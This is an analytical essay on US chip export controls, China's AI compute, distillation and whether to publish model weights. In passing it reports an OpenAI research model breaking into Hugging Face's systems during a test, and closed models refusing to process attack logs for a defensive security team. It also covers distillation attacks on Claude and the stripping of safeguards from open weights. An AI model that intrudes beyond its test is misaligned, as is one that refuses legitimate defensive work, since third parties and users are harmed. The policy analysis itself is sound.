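A developer that always has a tenth of the leader's computing power stays 17 months behind, however quickly both improve. A steady lag therefore doesn't show that the controls have failed. The lag grows only if the ratio of the developer's computing power to the leader's shrinks, and each halving of that ratio adds about five months.

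### Efficiency, copying and distillation

More efficient designs might explain the remaining factor, since the chip shortage gave Chinese laboratories a reason to develop them. Anson Ho doubts this in *Keeping up with the GPTs*. Efficiency closes the gap only if it helps the laboratory with fewer chips more than it helps its rivals, and American laboratories can use the methods DeepSeek publishes. They can also run more experiments to find new methods, and experiments use most of the computing that AI laboratories buy.

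Copying has a similar limit, because each side can copy the other. It also takes time. A laboratory that understood a rival's new method on the day of release might still need three months to train a model with it, while the rival kept improving.

Ho thinks distillation, training one model on another's outputs, helps laboratories catch up more. He guesses that it narrows a tenfold gap in computing by "several times", which is about the size of the missing factor. He admits that his evidence is patchy. Olmo 3 matched or beat similar open models with a sixth of the training tokens, but distillation was only part of the reason.

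Distillation also works less well as the student model gets smaller. DeepSeek's R1 answered 71.5% of a set of difficult science questions correctly, while a distilled model with nearly as many active weights scored 62.1% and one with 1.5 billion scored 33.8%. A student can't be trained until its teacher exists, so distillation can shorten a developer's lag but is a poor way to take the lead.

Chinese laboratories can also learn from each other. In *The Gala, the Suburbs, and the “Months Behind” Myth in LLM Labs*, the blogger aiproem cites unnamed people who say that DeepSeek publishes a strong base model, which other laboratories then train further. That is the kind of cost-sharing Hugging Face described, and it would leave the other laboratories dependent on DeepSeek, but it doesn't explain DeepSeek's own position.

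### How much computing power China can use

The comparison with a tenth also depends on counting China's chips correctly, and many of them were never legally sold. ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* counts the chips from each source separately. It converts every chip into "H100-equivalents" by dividing its peak speed in 8-bit arithmetic by the H100's.

| Source | H100-equivalents, best estimate | 90% range |
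|---|---|---|
| Legal purchases from foreign companies | 460,000 | 395,000–570,000 |
| Smuggled chips | 452,000 | 193,500–1,345,000 |
| Chinese-made chips | 904,000 | 560,000–1,100,000 |
| Chips rented abroad | 1,026,000 | 600,000–1,800,000 |
| Total | 2.8 million | 1.8–4.8 million |

That is about 14% of the 20 million H100-equivalents that the leading chip designers had supplied. A second estimate, which worked backwards from the computing China's models would need, also came to roughly 2.8 million.

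Smuggled and rented chips make up just over half of the total. If the controls had closed both routes and nothing had replaced them, China would have had about 1.4 million H100-equivalents. By the arithmetic above, losing half would add a little over five months to the lag. The actual effect would probably be smaller, because Chinese companies would have looked for other chips.

The smuggling figure is very uncertain. ChinaTalk's estimate for 2025 alone rose from 240,000 to 312,000 after news of an alleged plot by executives of the server maker Supermicro to sell $2.6 billion of Nvidia chips to China. Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* gives a higher total of 660,000 smuggled H100-equivalents through 2025, with a range of 290,000 to 1.6 million. As a partial check, customs records show that China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, while Malaysia recorded only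 $0.6 billion of exports to China.

Rented chips are even harder to count, because cloud companies don't publish how much they rent to Chinese customers. *How much US compute is China renting from the cloud?* puts the total between 670,000 and 9 million H100-equivalents. The upper bound is nearly half of the world's supply and is surely too high, but the public data cannot rule it out.

China's limits on sending users' data abroad are probably a bigger obstacle to training on chips rented overseas than distance is. ChinaTalk doubts that Chinese laboratories can use rented chips for large training runs, because of the delay in sending data over long distances. But a laboratory can run the whole job inside one foreign data centre, where the distance to China hardly matters.

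Other published shares are lower because they count different things. According to customs records, about 10% of the world's AI computing power since 2022 has ended up in China and 72% in the United States. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners explorer* counts Nvidia, AMD and Huawei chips bought by customers in mainland China, and puts Chinese companies' share at just over 5% at the end of 2025, and falling. By any of these measures, China has far less computing power than the United States, but the totals don't show how much of the gap is due to the controls.

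H100-equivalents also understate China's capacity for inference, which is running trained models for customers. Chinese companies legally bought about 1.5 million of Nvidia's H20s, which count as only 224,000 H100-equivalents because the chip is slow at arithmetic. But the H20 has very fast memory, and ChinaTalk considers it arguably better than the H100 for inference. China may therefore be much shorter of chips for training than for inference.

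### The case that the controls bite late

One reading is that the controls work slowly and that loopholes have so far kept the lag short. A chip remains useful for years after its sale. By ChinaTalk's count, Chinese customers bought about 116,000 H800s before the October 2023 update to the controls. DeepSeek trained V3 on 2,048 H800s, less than 2% of that total, so China already had enough chips to train models of that size.

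The leading training runs have since grown much larger. Ho points out that a stockpile from 2023 cannot match the data centres American companies are building, which each cost tens of billions of dollars and will hold millions of chips. He thinks the gap in capability is unlikely to narrow much over the next two or three years.

Huawei cannot yet make up the difference. Venkat Somala of Epoch AI estimates that it will produce less than 4% as much AI computing power as Nvidia in 2026. He thinks that share could fall to around 1% by 2028 if Huawei cannot get foreign memory chips, because Nvidia is growing faster. Memory seems to be the tightest limit. Wing VC's *China's Open-Weight Takeover*, an investor's analysis, estimates that Huawei could make at most 250,000 to 300,000 Ascend 910C-class chips in 2026. By ChinaTalk's conversion, that is at most 230,000 H100-equivalents, fewer than ChinaTalk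 thinks smugglers brought into China in 2025.

Chinese chips are also harder to use. Epoch AI's *Why China isn’t about to leap ahead of the West on compute* describes their software as buggy and poorly documented, and predicts that Chinese developers will prefer Western chips for training for at least the next few years. Ben Cottier, also of Epoch, estimates that Huawei's AI data centre in Horinger, Inner Mongolia, has 7% of the computing capacity of the world's largest, Colossus 2 in Tennessee.

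If this reading is right, the chip shortage should show in how Chinese laboratories run their businesses before it shows in their models' test scores. DeepSeek's limits on V4-Pro's service and its peak-hour pricing fit this prediction. Liang Wenfeng's complaints about chips fit it too, although by 2026 he was also asking investors for money that could buy more chips.

Model size is a less obvious sign, because Chinese laboratories now publish enormous models. But Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro activates only a small part of its weights for each token. If Moonshot trained it on as much text as DeepSeek used for V4-Pro, the main training run took

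6 × (104 × 10⁹) × (33 × 10¹²) ≈ 2.1 × 10²⁵ operations

That is less than a third of Epoch's speculative figure for GPT-5, which came out 15 months earlier. Moonshot could build a very large model that uses little computation per token. Either a shortage of chips or a desire for low running costs could explain that design.

Ho quotes Tang Jie of Zhipu as saying in early 2026 that the gap between Chinese and American AI might be "actually widening", though Tang did not blame chips in that remark. Measurements since then do not clearly support him, but AISI warns that open models may not make the large jumps in cyber skills that closed models recently made.

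The claim that the controls merely work slowly can be hard to disprove, because its supporters can always attribute a short lag to another loophole. The November 2026 rule on renting chips allows a better test because it covers the largest source in ChinaTalk's table. If China's share of computing power falls sharply by 2028 and the lag stays at six to eight months, the claim will be much weaker.

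### The case that they bought little and built a competitor

The small lag supports the opposite reading. After four years of controls, Chinese laboratories were only months behind, and on AISI's cyber tests they had narrowed the gap. A model that is months behind is still good enough for many purchases. *Are Open Models Catching Up?* (Cloutier, Kan and colleagues, SemiAnalysis, 2026) argues that GLM-5.3 and Kimi K3 can do many of the coding and agent tasks behind Anthropic's rapid revenue growth.

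Jensen Huang, who has an obvious interest in selling chips, called the controls a failure in May 2025 and said that Nvidia's share of the Chinese market had fallen from about 95% to 50% in four years. The customers Nvidia lost gave Chinese chipmakers money and experience. ChinaTalk estimates that Chinese-made chips provide half of the computing power inside China, and that Huawei made more than three quarters of that half. Beijing's limits on H200 imports suggest that it now values its own chip industry more than some extra computing power.

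China wanted its own AI chips before 2022, and Huawei was already selling Ascend chips by then. The controls did not create Huawei's chip business, but they gave it customers who could no longer count on Nvidia. The controls on chipmaking equipment and memory are also why Huawei makes so few chips. The claim that Washington built a competitor is therefore a better argument against barring Nvidia's sales than against restricting the tools Huawei needs.

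Even without the controls, Chinese laboratories might have bought fewer chips than American ones because they have less money. Epoch finds that the six leading Chinese AI companies earn about a tenth of OpenAI and Anthropic's combined AI revenue. If money was the main limit, the controls explain only part of the tenfold gap. But the estimated scale of smuggling strongly suggests that Chinese buyers wanted, and could pay for, many more advanced chips than they could legally get. The chip shortage may also have reduced Chinese companies' revenue by limiting how many customers they could serve.

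The controls very probably left China with less computing power than it would otherwise have had, but how many months they added to the capability lag is much less certain. Suppose Chinese laboratories would have had a fifth of the leader's computing power without the controls, instead of a tenth. Computing power alone would then have put them 12 months behind instead of 17, so the controls would account for about five months of the lag. If they would have had a third, the controls would account for nine months. There is no good evidence for either the fifth or the third, and distillation could have offset part of the effect.

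### Why Chinese models can lead in downloads

Chinese models lead in downloads, but chip controls may still have held back Chinese capability. The most capable American models are closed, so a Chinese model only has to beat other open-weight models to lead in downloads. Based on CAISI's results, GLM-5.2 was probably the best open-weight model in the world in June 2026, but it was still about six months behind the best closed models.

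Downloading a Chinese model also uses none of its developer's AI chips, and neither does running it on an American host through OpenRouter. Both count as use of Chinese AI, but they are weak evidence of how many chips China has.

Customers may also accept a model that is several months old if it costs less. CAISI compared V4-Pro with GPT-5.4 mini, a cheap closed American model of about the same ability, on seven tests at the prices of the time. Depending on the test, V4-Pro was anywhere from 53% cheaper to 41% more expensive. Much of its large discount against the best American models is therefore the ordinary discount for a weaker model. A developer that is short of chips can still do well by selling to customers who don't need the best model available.

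## What restricting a model achieves when similar models can be downloaded

Attackers don't always need the best model. If an open-weight model can do what they want, restricting a better closed model barely slows them down and may hinder people who were using it for defence. Export law makes this problem hard to avoid, because it can restrict closed weights but hardly restricts published ones.

### Published weights in export law

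US export regulations don't apply to published software and technology, as the National Law Review explains. A licence decision depends on who will receive the goods, and a public download has no particular recipient. The AI Diffusion Rule of January 2025 kept this exclusion when it created category 4E091, its control on model weights.

Category 4E091 covered the weights of closed models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, and required a licence to send them to any country. BIS used training computation as a proxy for a model's performance, according to Perkins Coie's *BIS Publishes Bold New Artificial Intelligence Diffusion Framework*. The proxy was loose, since GPT-5, one of the best models of 2025, would have fallen below the limit by Epoch AI's speculative estimate. Operations used in fine-tuning counted towards the total, and an open-weight model's licence terms could affect whether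 its weights qualified as published (WilmerHale's *BIS Issues Long-Awaited Export Controls on AI* (2025)).

The control would also have loosened as developers published larger models. Suppose a laboratory anywhere in the world had released a model trained with 3 × 10²⁶ operations. Closed models trained with less than that would no longer have needed a licence. A company could also have built a closed model on an open-weight one without a licence, provided it added no more than a quarter of the computation behind the most advanced open-weight model, or 2.5 × 10²⁵ operations if that was higher. In this example the allowance would be

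0.25 × (3 × 10²⁶) = 7.5 × 10²⁵ operations

Withholding what people can already download achieves little. But under these terms, a Chinese laboratory could also have loosened an American export control by publishing a large enough model. China's draft rules of October 2026 use the same figure of 10²⁶ operations, but would require a laboratory to get a licence before publishing.

*The Open-Weight Paradox*, an essay on the forum LessWrong, objects that the American control covered only a narrow class of models because it excluded published weights. That is true by number, but the most capable models at the time were closed.

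BIS never enforced category 4E091 and removed it in November 2026. The government instead restricted Fable 5 and Mythos 5 through a June order that Chris McGuire, a former State Department and White House official, described on ChinaTalk's *Emergency Pod* as an "is-informed" letter. BIS uses these letters to tell one company privately that it needs a licence for a particular export. Nothing about the episode appeared in the Federal Register, where agencies publish their rules, according to National Law Review's *Choosing Between U.S. and Chinese AI Models*. Such a letter works only if the company still controls access to the model, as Anthropic did.

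A future US rule requiring a licence to publish weights would also face a constitutional challenge. In 2000 a federal appeals court held that the First Amendment protects software source code. That ruling may not extend to weights, because people read source code but not a list of 70 billion numbers. Vagle (2026), in *A First Amendment Approach to Regulating AI Model Weights*, considers it unclear whether weights are speech but recommends that any licensing system include First Amendment protections.

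### The points of control that remain

*How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models* (Khawam, 2026) accepts that developers lose control of a model once they publish it, but argues that export controls can still work, though "only at the right chokepoints", meaning stages that are hard to get around. FDD (2025), a Washington think tank that favours tighter controls, names four chokepoints: chips, the networks that link them, advanced memory and knowledge of how to build models. The first three are physical goods, and restricting them affects future models but not the ones people already have.

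| Point of control | What a government or company can do there | What limits it |
|---|---|---|
| Chips, memory and networks | Slow the training of future models | Existing weights keep working |
| Unpublished weights | Require a licence to export them; guard against theft | Ends when anyone publishes or leaks them |
| Access to a closed model | Refuse customers, watch for misuse, switch the model off | Customers may have a substitute |
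| A closed model's answers | Detect and block distillation | Resellers, and other providers with weaker defences |
| Hosting of open-weight models | Make hosts check customers or drop a model | Users can go to a host abroad or use their own machines |
| Downloaded copies | Almost nothing | |

### Who has to wait

Advocates mostly present restriction as a way to gain time. FDD argues that well-designed controls delay China's training and use of leading models while the United States deploys its own faster. But a restriction delays people only until they find an adequate substitute, so it doesn't delay anyone who already has one. In *Who Does Withholding Delay?*, Commey (2026) models this mathematically.

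A laboratory withholds a model that people could use for attack or defence, and everyone who wants it looks for something equivalent. Each group finds a substitute at a constant rate, λ, so a person who has searched for two years is no likelier to succeed next month than one who started yesterday. The average wait is 1 ÷ λ years, and the chance of still having no substitute after t years is

e^(−λt)

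Commey sets λ at 0.95 for sophisticated adversaries, such as state agencies and organised criminals, and at 0.70 for the many scattered organisations and volunteers who defend software. The adversaries are faster because they can steal weights, distil a model or buy access through intermediaries. Casual misusers can do little of this, so their rate is close to zero.

| Group | Average wait | Have a substitute after a year | What publishing would add |
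|---|---|---|---|
| Sophisticated adversaries | 1.05 years | 61% | 39% |
| Scattered defenders | 1.43 years | 50% | 50% |
| Casual misusers | Very long | Almost none | Nearly 100% |

If the laboratory had published the model at the start, everyone would have it after a year. The last column shows how much of the model's value each group would gain on average from publication because it would not otherwise have found an equivalent by then.

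Commey assumed these rates to illustrate the argument, and there isn't enough evidence to estimate the real ones. The percentages also assume that the model is equally useful to attackers and defenders. But in the full simulation, the model is worth 1.10 units to attackers and 0.95 to defenders. Publishing it then adds nearly the same amount for each, 0.43 units for attackers and 0.47 for defenders.

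Assuming a constant rate may also be wrong. On tests, the best open-weight models are four to eight months behind the closed ones. If an open equivalent always appeared after six months, withholding a model would delay people by six months and make no difference after a year. But some people's waits differ from the lag in test scores. A state that steals the closed model's weights waits less. A small hospital waits longer if it can't run the open model, for example because it lacks the 64 or more AI chips that Moonshot recommends for Kimi K3.

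K3 is also so large that few casual misusers could run it themselves. Most would have to rent it from a host, which can check its customers and close accounts, so the "nearly 100%" figure is probably too high for the largest models.

### Why the model doesn't settle whether to publish

Publishing can do more harm than good even if it helps defenders more than sophisticated adversaries. Suppose that, over the year, full access would let defenders prevent $10 million of damage, while sophisticated adversaries could cause $8 million and casual misusers $3 million. Publishing would prevent

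0.50 × 10 = $5.0 million

and cause

(0.39 × 8) + (1.00 × 3) ≈ $6.1 million

so the laboratory should withhold the model. If casual misusers would cause only $1 million of damage, publishing comes out about $0.9 million ahead, before we count the cost of never being able to take the model back.

Different waiting times for a substitute can also reverse the ranking. In one of Commey's examples, defenders find substitutes much faster than adversaries do, so publishing adds 82% of the model's value for adversaries but only 22% for defenders.

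Commey also compared four policies across 2,048 combinations of assumptions. Publishing with safeguards did best in 43.6% of them, and giving selected defenders a copy before publishing did best in 31.3%. Keeping the model on a controlled service did best in 18.3%, and publishing with minimal restrictions did best in 6.8%. These percentages depend on the range of assumptions, so they are not probabilities. With wider ranges, the controlled service did best in 32.3% of cases, and with narrower ones in 7.7%.

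An early copy is useful only if defenders put protection in place before adversaries find a substitute and before everyone else gets the model. Commey assumes that defenders do this at a rate, μ, of 2.5 a year. The chance that a defender finishes in time is then

μ ÷ (μ + λ) × (1 − e^(−(μ + λ)t))

For a head start of one year, that is 70%. For 13 days, the length of OpenAI's limited preview of GPT-5.6, it is 8%.

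For this question, the weakest assumption is that attackers and defenders find substitutes independently. That fits theft, but when Zhipu or Moonshot publishes a strong model, both groups can download it the same day. The one-year percentages would stay the same, since each depends only on the rate at which one group finds substitutes. But attackers would probably spend less time with a capability that defenders lack, which weakens the argument that withholding a model gives attackers an advantage.

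### What the June suspension delayed

The government acted against Fable 5 because the model was good at finding and exploiting software flaws, so a substitute would have to be good at both. Anthropic said other available models could find the flaws that the Amazon researchers had found. If so, the order did not delay anyone in finding those flaws.

Working exploits were harder to get elsewhere. GLM-5.2 was months behind the best closed models. Even Kimi K3, whose weights came out in late July, never managed to run arbitrary code in the government test of 41 software flaws. It scored 32% overall, compared with 24% for the best earlier open-weight model, according to Woodward and Rogoyski.

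K3 was a better substitute for attacking a simulated company network. It reached step 17 of 32 on average, against 28.5 for the leading American models. It completed the attack once in ten attempts, while the strongest closed models did so six or seven times. An attacker who can keep trying may not mind the difference. If the attempts are independent, the chance that at least one of ten succeeds is

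1 − 0.9¹⁰ ≈ 65%

which is about what the best closed models manage in one. A single success is thin evidence for a rate of 10%, however, and on a real network the failed attempts would give defenders more chances to notice. Retrying also helps much less with a task the model has never completed, such as the most serious exploits.

The cost of retrying is a small obstacle. Commey cites AISI's July estimate that a long attack run cost about $85 with Claude Opus 4.5 or 4.6 and $46 with GLM-5.2.

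The suspension of Fable 5 therefore withheld a capability that attackers probably couldn't download, but it lasted only 19 days. At Commey's assumed rate, about 5% of sophisticated adversaries would have found a substitute in that time. The rest could try Fable 5 again in July. By then Anthropic had added its filter against the Amazon technique. The filter probably did more lasting good than the suspension, and it didn't require cutting off foreign customers.

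Most of the people who lost access were ordinary customers, and some worked in defensive security. Mythos 5 was meant for that work, but it returned only for approved American organisations, so partners in allied countries waited longest.

Companies' own safeguards can delay defenders too. In July 2026 an OpenAI research model broke into the systems of Hugging Face, an American company, during an internal OpenAI test. Hugging Face's security team wanted to use AI to analyze more than 17,000 recorded events, but the closed American models it tried refused to process real attack commands. The team finished the analysis with GLM-5.2, a Chinese open-weight model, on its own machines, which also kept the evidence inside the company. Commey points out that nobody ran a matched comparison, so we can't tell how much GLM-5.2 contributed.

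### Distillation as a leak

Restricting who may use a closed model achieves little if the people it excludes can still get the model's answers. A laboratory that can't open a Claude account could pay an intermediary to collect millions of Claude's answers, then train its own model on them. If it publishes that model, everyone in effect gets the access the intermediary had.

American laboratories have accused Chinese developers of this since at least early 2025. In October 2026 Anthropic reported industrial-scale attempts to extract Claude's reasoning, the working it writes out before answering. *Washington Is Not Banning Chinese Open-Weight Models—Yet It Is Taking Action* (Zhou, 2026) reports that the company stopped users from editing a conversation's history, which had helped them extract reasoning, and kept its older models from reading the reasoning of newer ones. The company also built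 a system to detect bulk extraction, reduced suspects' usage limits and closed tens of thousands of accounts. Anthropic says these steps cut the amount of reasoning people could extract by 90 to 99%.

Outsiders can check very little of this. A company that runs thousands of agents also sends huge numbers of similar requests, so volume alone doesn't prove distillation. Anthropic reports a false-positive rate below 0.1%. If that rate is per account, a provider with 5 million honest customers could wrongly flag up to 5,000 of them.

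How much distillation contributed to the Chinese models is also disputed. Anson Ho guesses that it closes a large part of the computing gap, but the evidence is patchy. Removing 90% of the extracted text would not necessarily remove 90% of what a student model learns, since the remaining 10% may be enough for some skills.

The benefit of stopping distillation also depends on the other routes to a substitute. In Commey's model, the rates for independent routes add up. Suppose an adversary's yearly rates are 0.25 for theft, 0.30 for distillation and 0.40 for another laboratory publishing an equivalent, or 0.95 in all. Ending distillation would reduce the total to 0.65 and lengthen the average wait from 1.05 years to 1.54, a gain of almost six months. But if other laboratories publish equivalents at a rate of 2.0 a year, the gain is only

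(1 ÷ 2.25) − (1 ÷ 2.55) ≈ 0.05 years

or about 19 days. This understates the benefit if the laboratories that publish those equivalents rely on distillation themselves, because blocking it would slow them as well.

So far, the companies have done more than the government about distillation. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent floated sanctions in July, after K3's release, according to Trivium China's *Kimi K3 Was So Good It Freaked Out Two Governments*. In September Lawfare reported him saying they were "on the table". By mid-October the government had not put any Chinese open-weight developer on the Entity List, its main trade blacklist, over distillation. David Sacks, a former AI adviser to the Trump administration, suggested that the companies' defences made government action less urgent. Anthropic wants other providers to adopt similar defences, because distillers can otherwise move to the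 service with the weakest ones.

### Washington's response to Chinese open-weight models

The United States has not banned Chinese open-weight models from commercial use. Its measures and proposals have other aims, and few would stop a foreign attacker from downloading a model.

| Response | Main aim | Latest known status |
|---|---|---|
| Rule on renting chips | Slow the training of future Chinese models | In force since 19 November 2026; open for comment until 19 January 2027 |
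| Sanctions over distillation | Punish and deter copying | Under discussion in September |
| China FIREWALL Act | Keep Chinese models out of federal agencies | Introduced on 1 October; still a bill in mid-October |
| Section 1651 of the Senate's defence bill | Keep them out of the Defense Department | Still a proposal in mid-October |
| Support for American open-weight models | Give users an alternative | White House policy since 2025; mostly private investment |

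John Moolenaar, who chairs the House Select Committee on the CCP, said in its *Commerce Rule Closes Loophole China Was Exploiting* (2026) that the November rule on renting chips would help protect "America's lead in the AI race". The rule can apply to chips already installed abroad. A foreign data centre needs permission if it begins using them to provide large amounts of computing to a Chinese company, according to National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026). WilmerHale notes that BIS had previously backed a bill to give it authority over remote access, apparently because it thought it lacked that authority, and this could be used to argue against the rule in court.

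Chip controls are the measure most likely to delay new substitutes. In the example above, halving the rate at which other laboratories publish equivalents, from 2.0 a year to 1.0, would add about three months to the adversary's average wait. Nobody knows whether the rule will have an effect that large. Just Security argues that export controls may delay competitors but can no longer determine who leads in AI, because open-weight releases and their users spread innovation so widely. By late November, The Information's *Chinese AI Firms Confront Dire Future* described much worse prospects for the Chinese laboratories, which were losing access to both chips and American models' outputs.

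The procurement bans aim to limit dependence on Chinese models. Supporters of restrictions worry about censorship and sensitive data flowing to Beijing. Keeping a model out of a federal agency addresses those worries for that agency, but leaves the model available to everyone else.

The bills also cover software that companies build on Chinese models, so they could affect many more businesses than a ban on the models alone would. Under the FIREWALL Act, an American company could lose its federal sales because its product uses Qwen. The Senate provision names ten developers, including DeepSeek, Alibaba and Moonshot, and extends to models derived from theirs through fine-tuning, merging or distillation. A model's origins can be hard to prove after several rounds of merging and retraining, so a contractor may find it simpler to avoid Chinese models altogether.

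Some in Washington have also discussed making companies liable for hosting Chinese models. Such liability would probably change American use more than a procurement ban would, because American companies serve much of the Chinese models' traffic on OpenRouter, though some of that traffic could move to hosts abroad.

The administration's policy is to promote American open-weight models. Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, said in August 2025 that officials were debating a ban a year earlier, and suggested that the administration opposed export controls on these models (Export Compliance Daily's *White House Official* (2025)). Just Security argues that such controls would force developers to check who was downloading a model, which would destroy open access without dealing with misuse within the United States.

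Twenty-five companies, including Nvidia, Meta and Microsoft, warned against broad restrictions on open models in a letter called "Open Weights and American AI Leadership", which they signed on 24 July 2026. OpenAI, Google and SpaceX added their names that weekend, and by September the letter had more than 230 signers. Nvidia had a clear commercial interest in opposing the restrictions, since it sells chips to whoever runs open models. It has also invested about $800 million in Reflection AI, an American start-up that released its first open-weight model, Beam, in October.

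Anthropic had not signed the letter by 27 July. Constantin (2026), in *Anthropic's open-weights silence after its own Fable 5 ban*, argues that the company had made the letter's argument on its own behalf in June. The two positions aren't really inconsistent, because a company can object to an order against a model it can still monitor and correct, as Anthropic did, while opposing the release of models that nobody can correct.

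Government computing could help too. The Energy Department's Genesis Mission, which President Trump launched in November 2025, is meant to use the department's supercomputers and scientific data to train AI models for research. The order that created it did not require the department to publish the models' weights.

Promoting American open-weight models makes it harder to keep AI capabilities from China. Commey notes that this support may help defenders at home while giving people abroad substitutes for restricted models sooner. Many Chinese laboratories built their early models on Meta's Llama, and they can download Beam just as easily. The policy makes more sense as a way to compete for customers than as a way to limit China's access.

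### Weights that nobody can recall

The safety case against publishing weights is that a developer who keeps them private can withdraw or modify a model after discovering a problem. Anthropic took Fable 5 offline within hours and returned it with a new filter in less than three weeks. If it had published the weights, people with copies could have kept using the old version and trained away its built-in safeguards.

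Running a closed model also lets its developer see some misuse. In September 2025 Anthropic detected a group, which it linked to the Chinese state, using its coding agent against about 30 organisations. Woodward and Rogoyski report that the AI did an estimated 80 to 90% of the tactical work. Limits on access had not kept the attackers out, but Anthropic could see what they were doing. No provider would have been monitoring the attackers if they had run an open-weight model on their own machines.

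Removable safeguards still have some value, because many casual misusers won't know how to remove them or won't bother. In Commey's main example, they deter 62% of casual misuse and reduce the model's usefulness to legitimate defenders by 13%, though both numbers are assumptions. K3's safeguards did not stop it from attempting attacks when government testers asked. Moonshot later left cybersecurity material out of K3.1 Pro's training data, which may be harder to undo because a user would have to teach the model the missing skills.

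Not being able to reverse a decision is a reason to wait before making it. Suppose a laboratory sees a 90% chance that publishing a model would bring $100 million of benefits, and a 10% chance that it would cause $2 billion of harm. On average, publishing now is worth

(0.9 × 100) − (0.1 × 2,000) = −$110 million

If six months of testing would show which outcome to expect, and the delay would reduce the benefits by $20 million, waiting is worth 0.9 × $80 million = $72 million.

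The availability of similar models, a common argument for publishing, reduces both the benefits and the harm of publishing but doesn't by itself justify it. If those models already account for 90% of both, the figures shrink to about −$11 million and $7 million, and waiting is still better. Availability favours publishing if attackers already have good substitutes and defenders don't.

Keeping a model closed also carries risks. A thief could steal the weights, or a government could cut off defenders who depend on the service, as happened to Mythos 5's foreign partners. The danger from a published model can also fade, because old copies are less useful to attackers once people have fixed the software flaws the model can find. A model that could help someone make a biological weapon would probably stay dangerous for much longer, so the case for withholding its weights is stronger.
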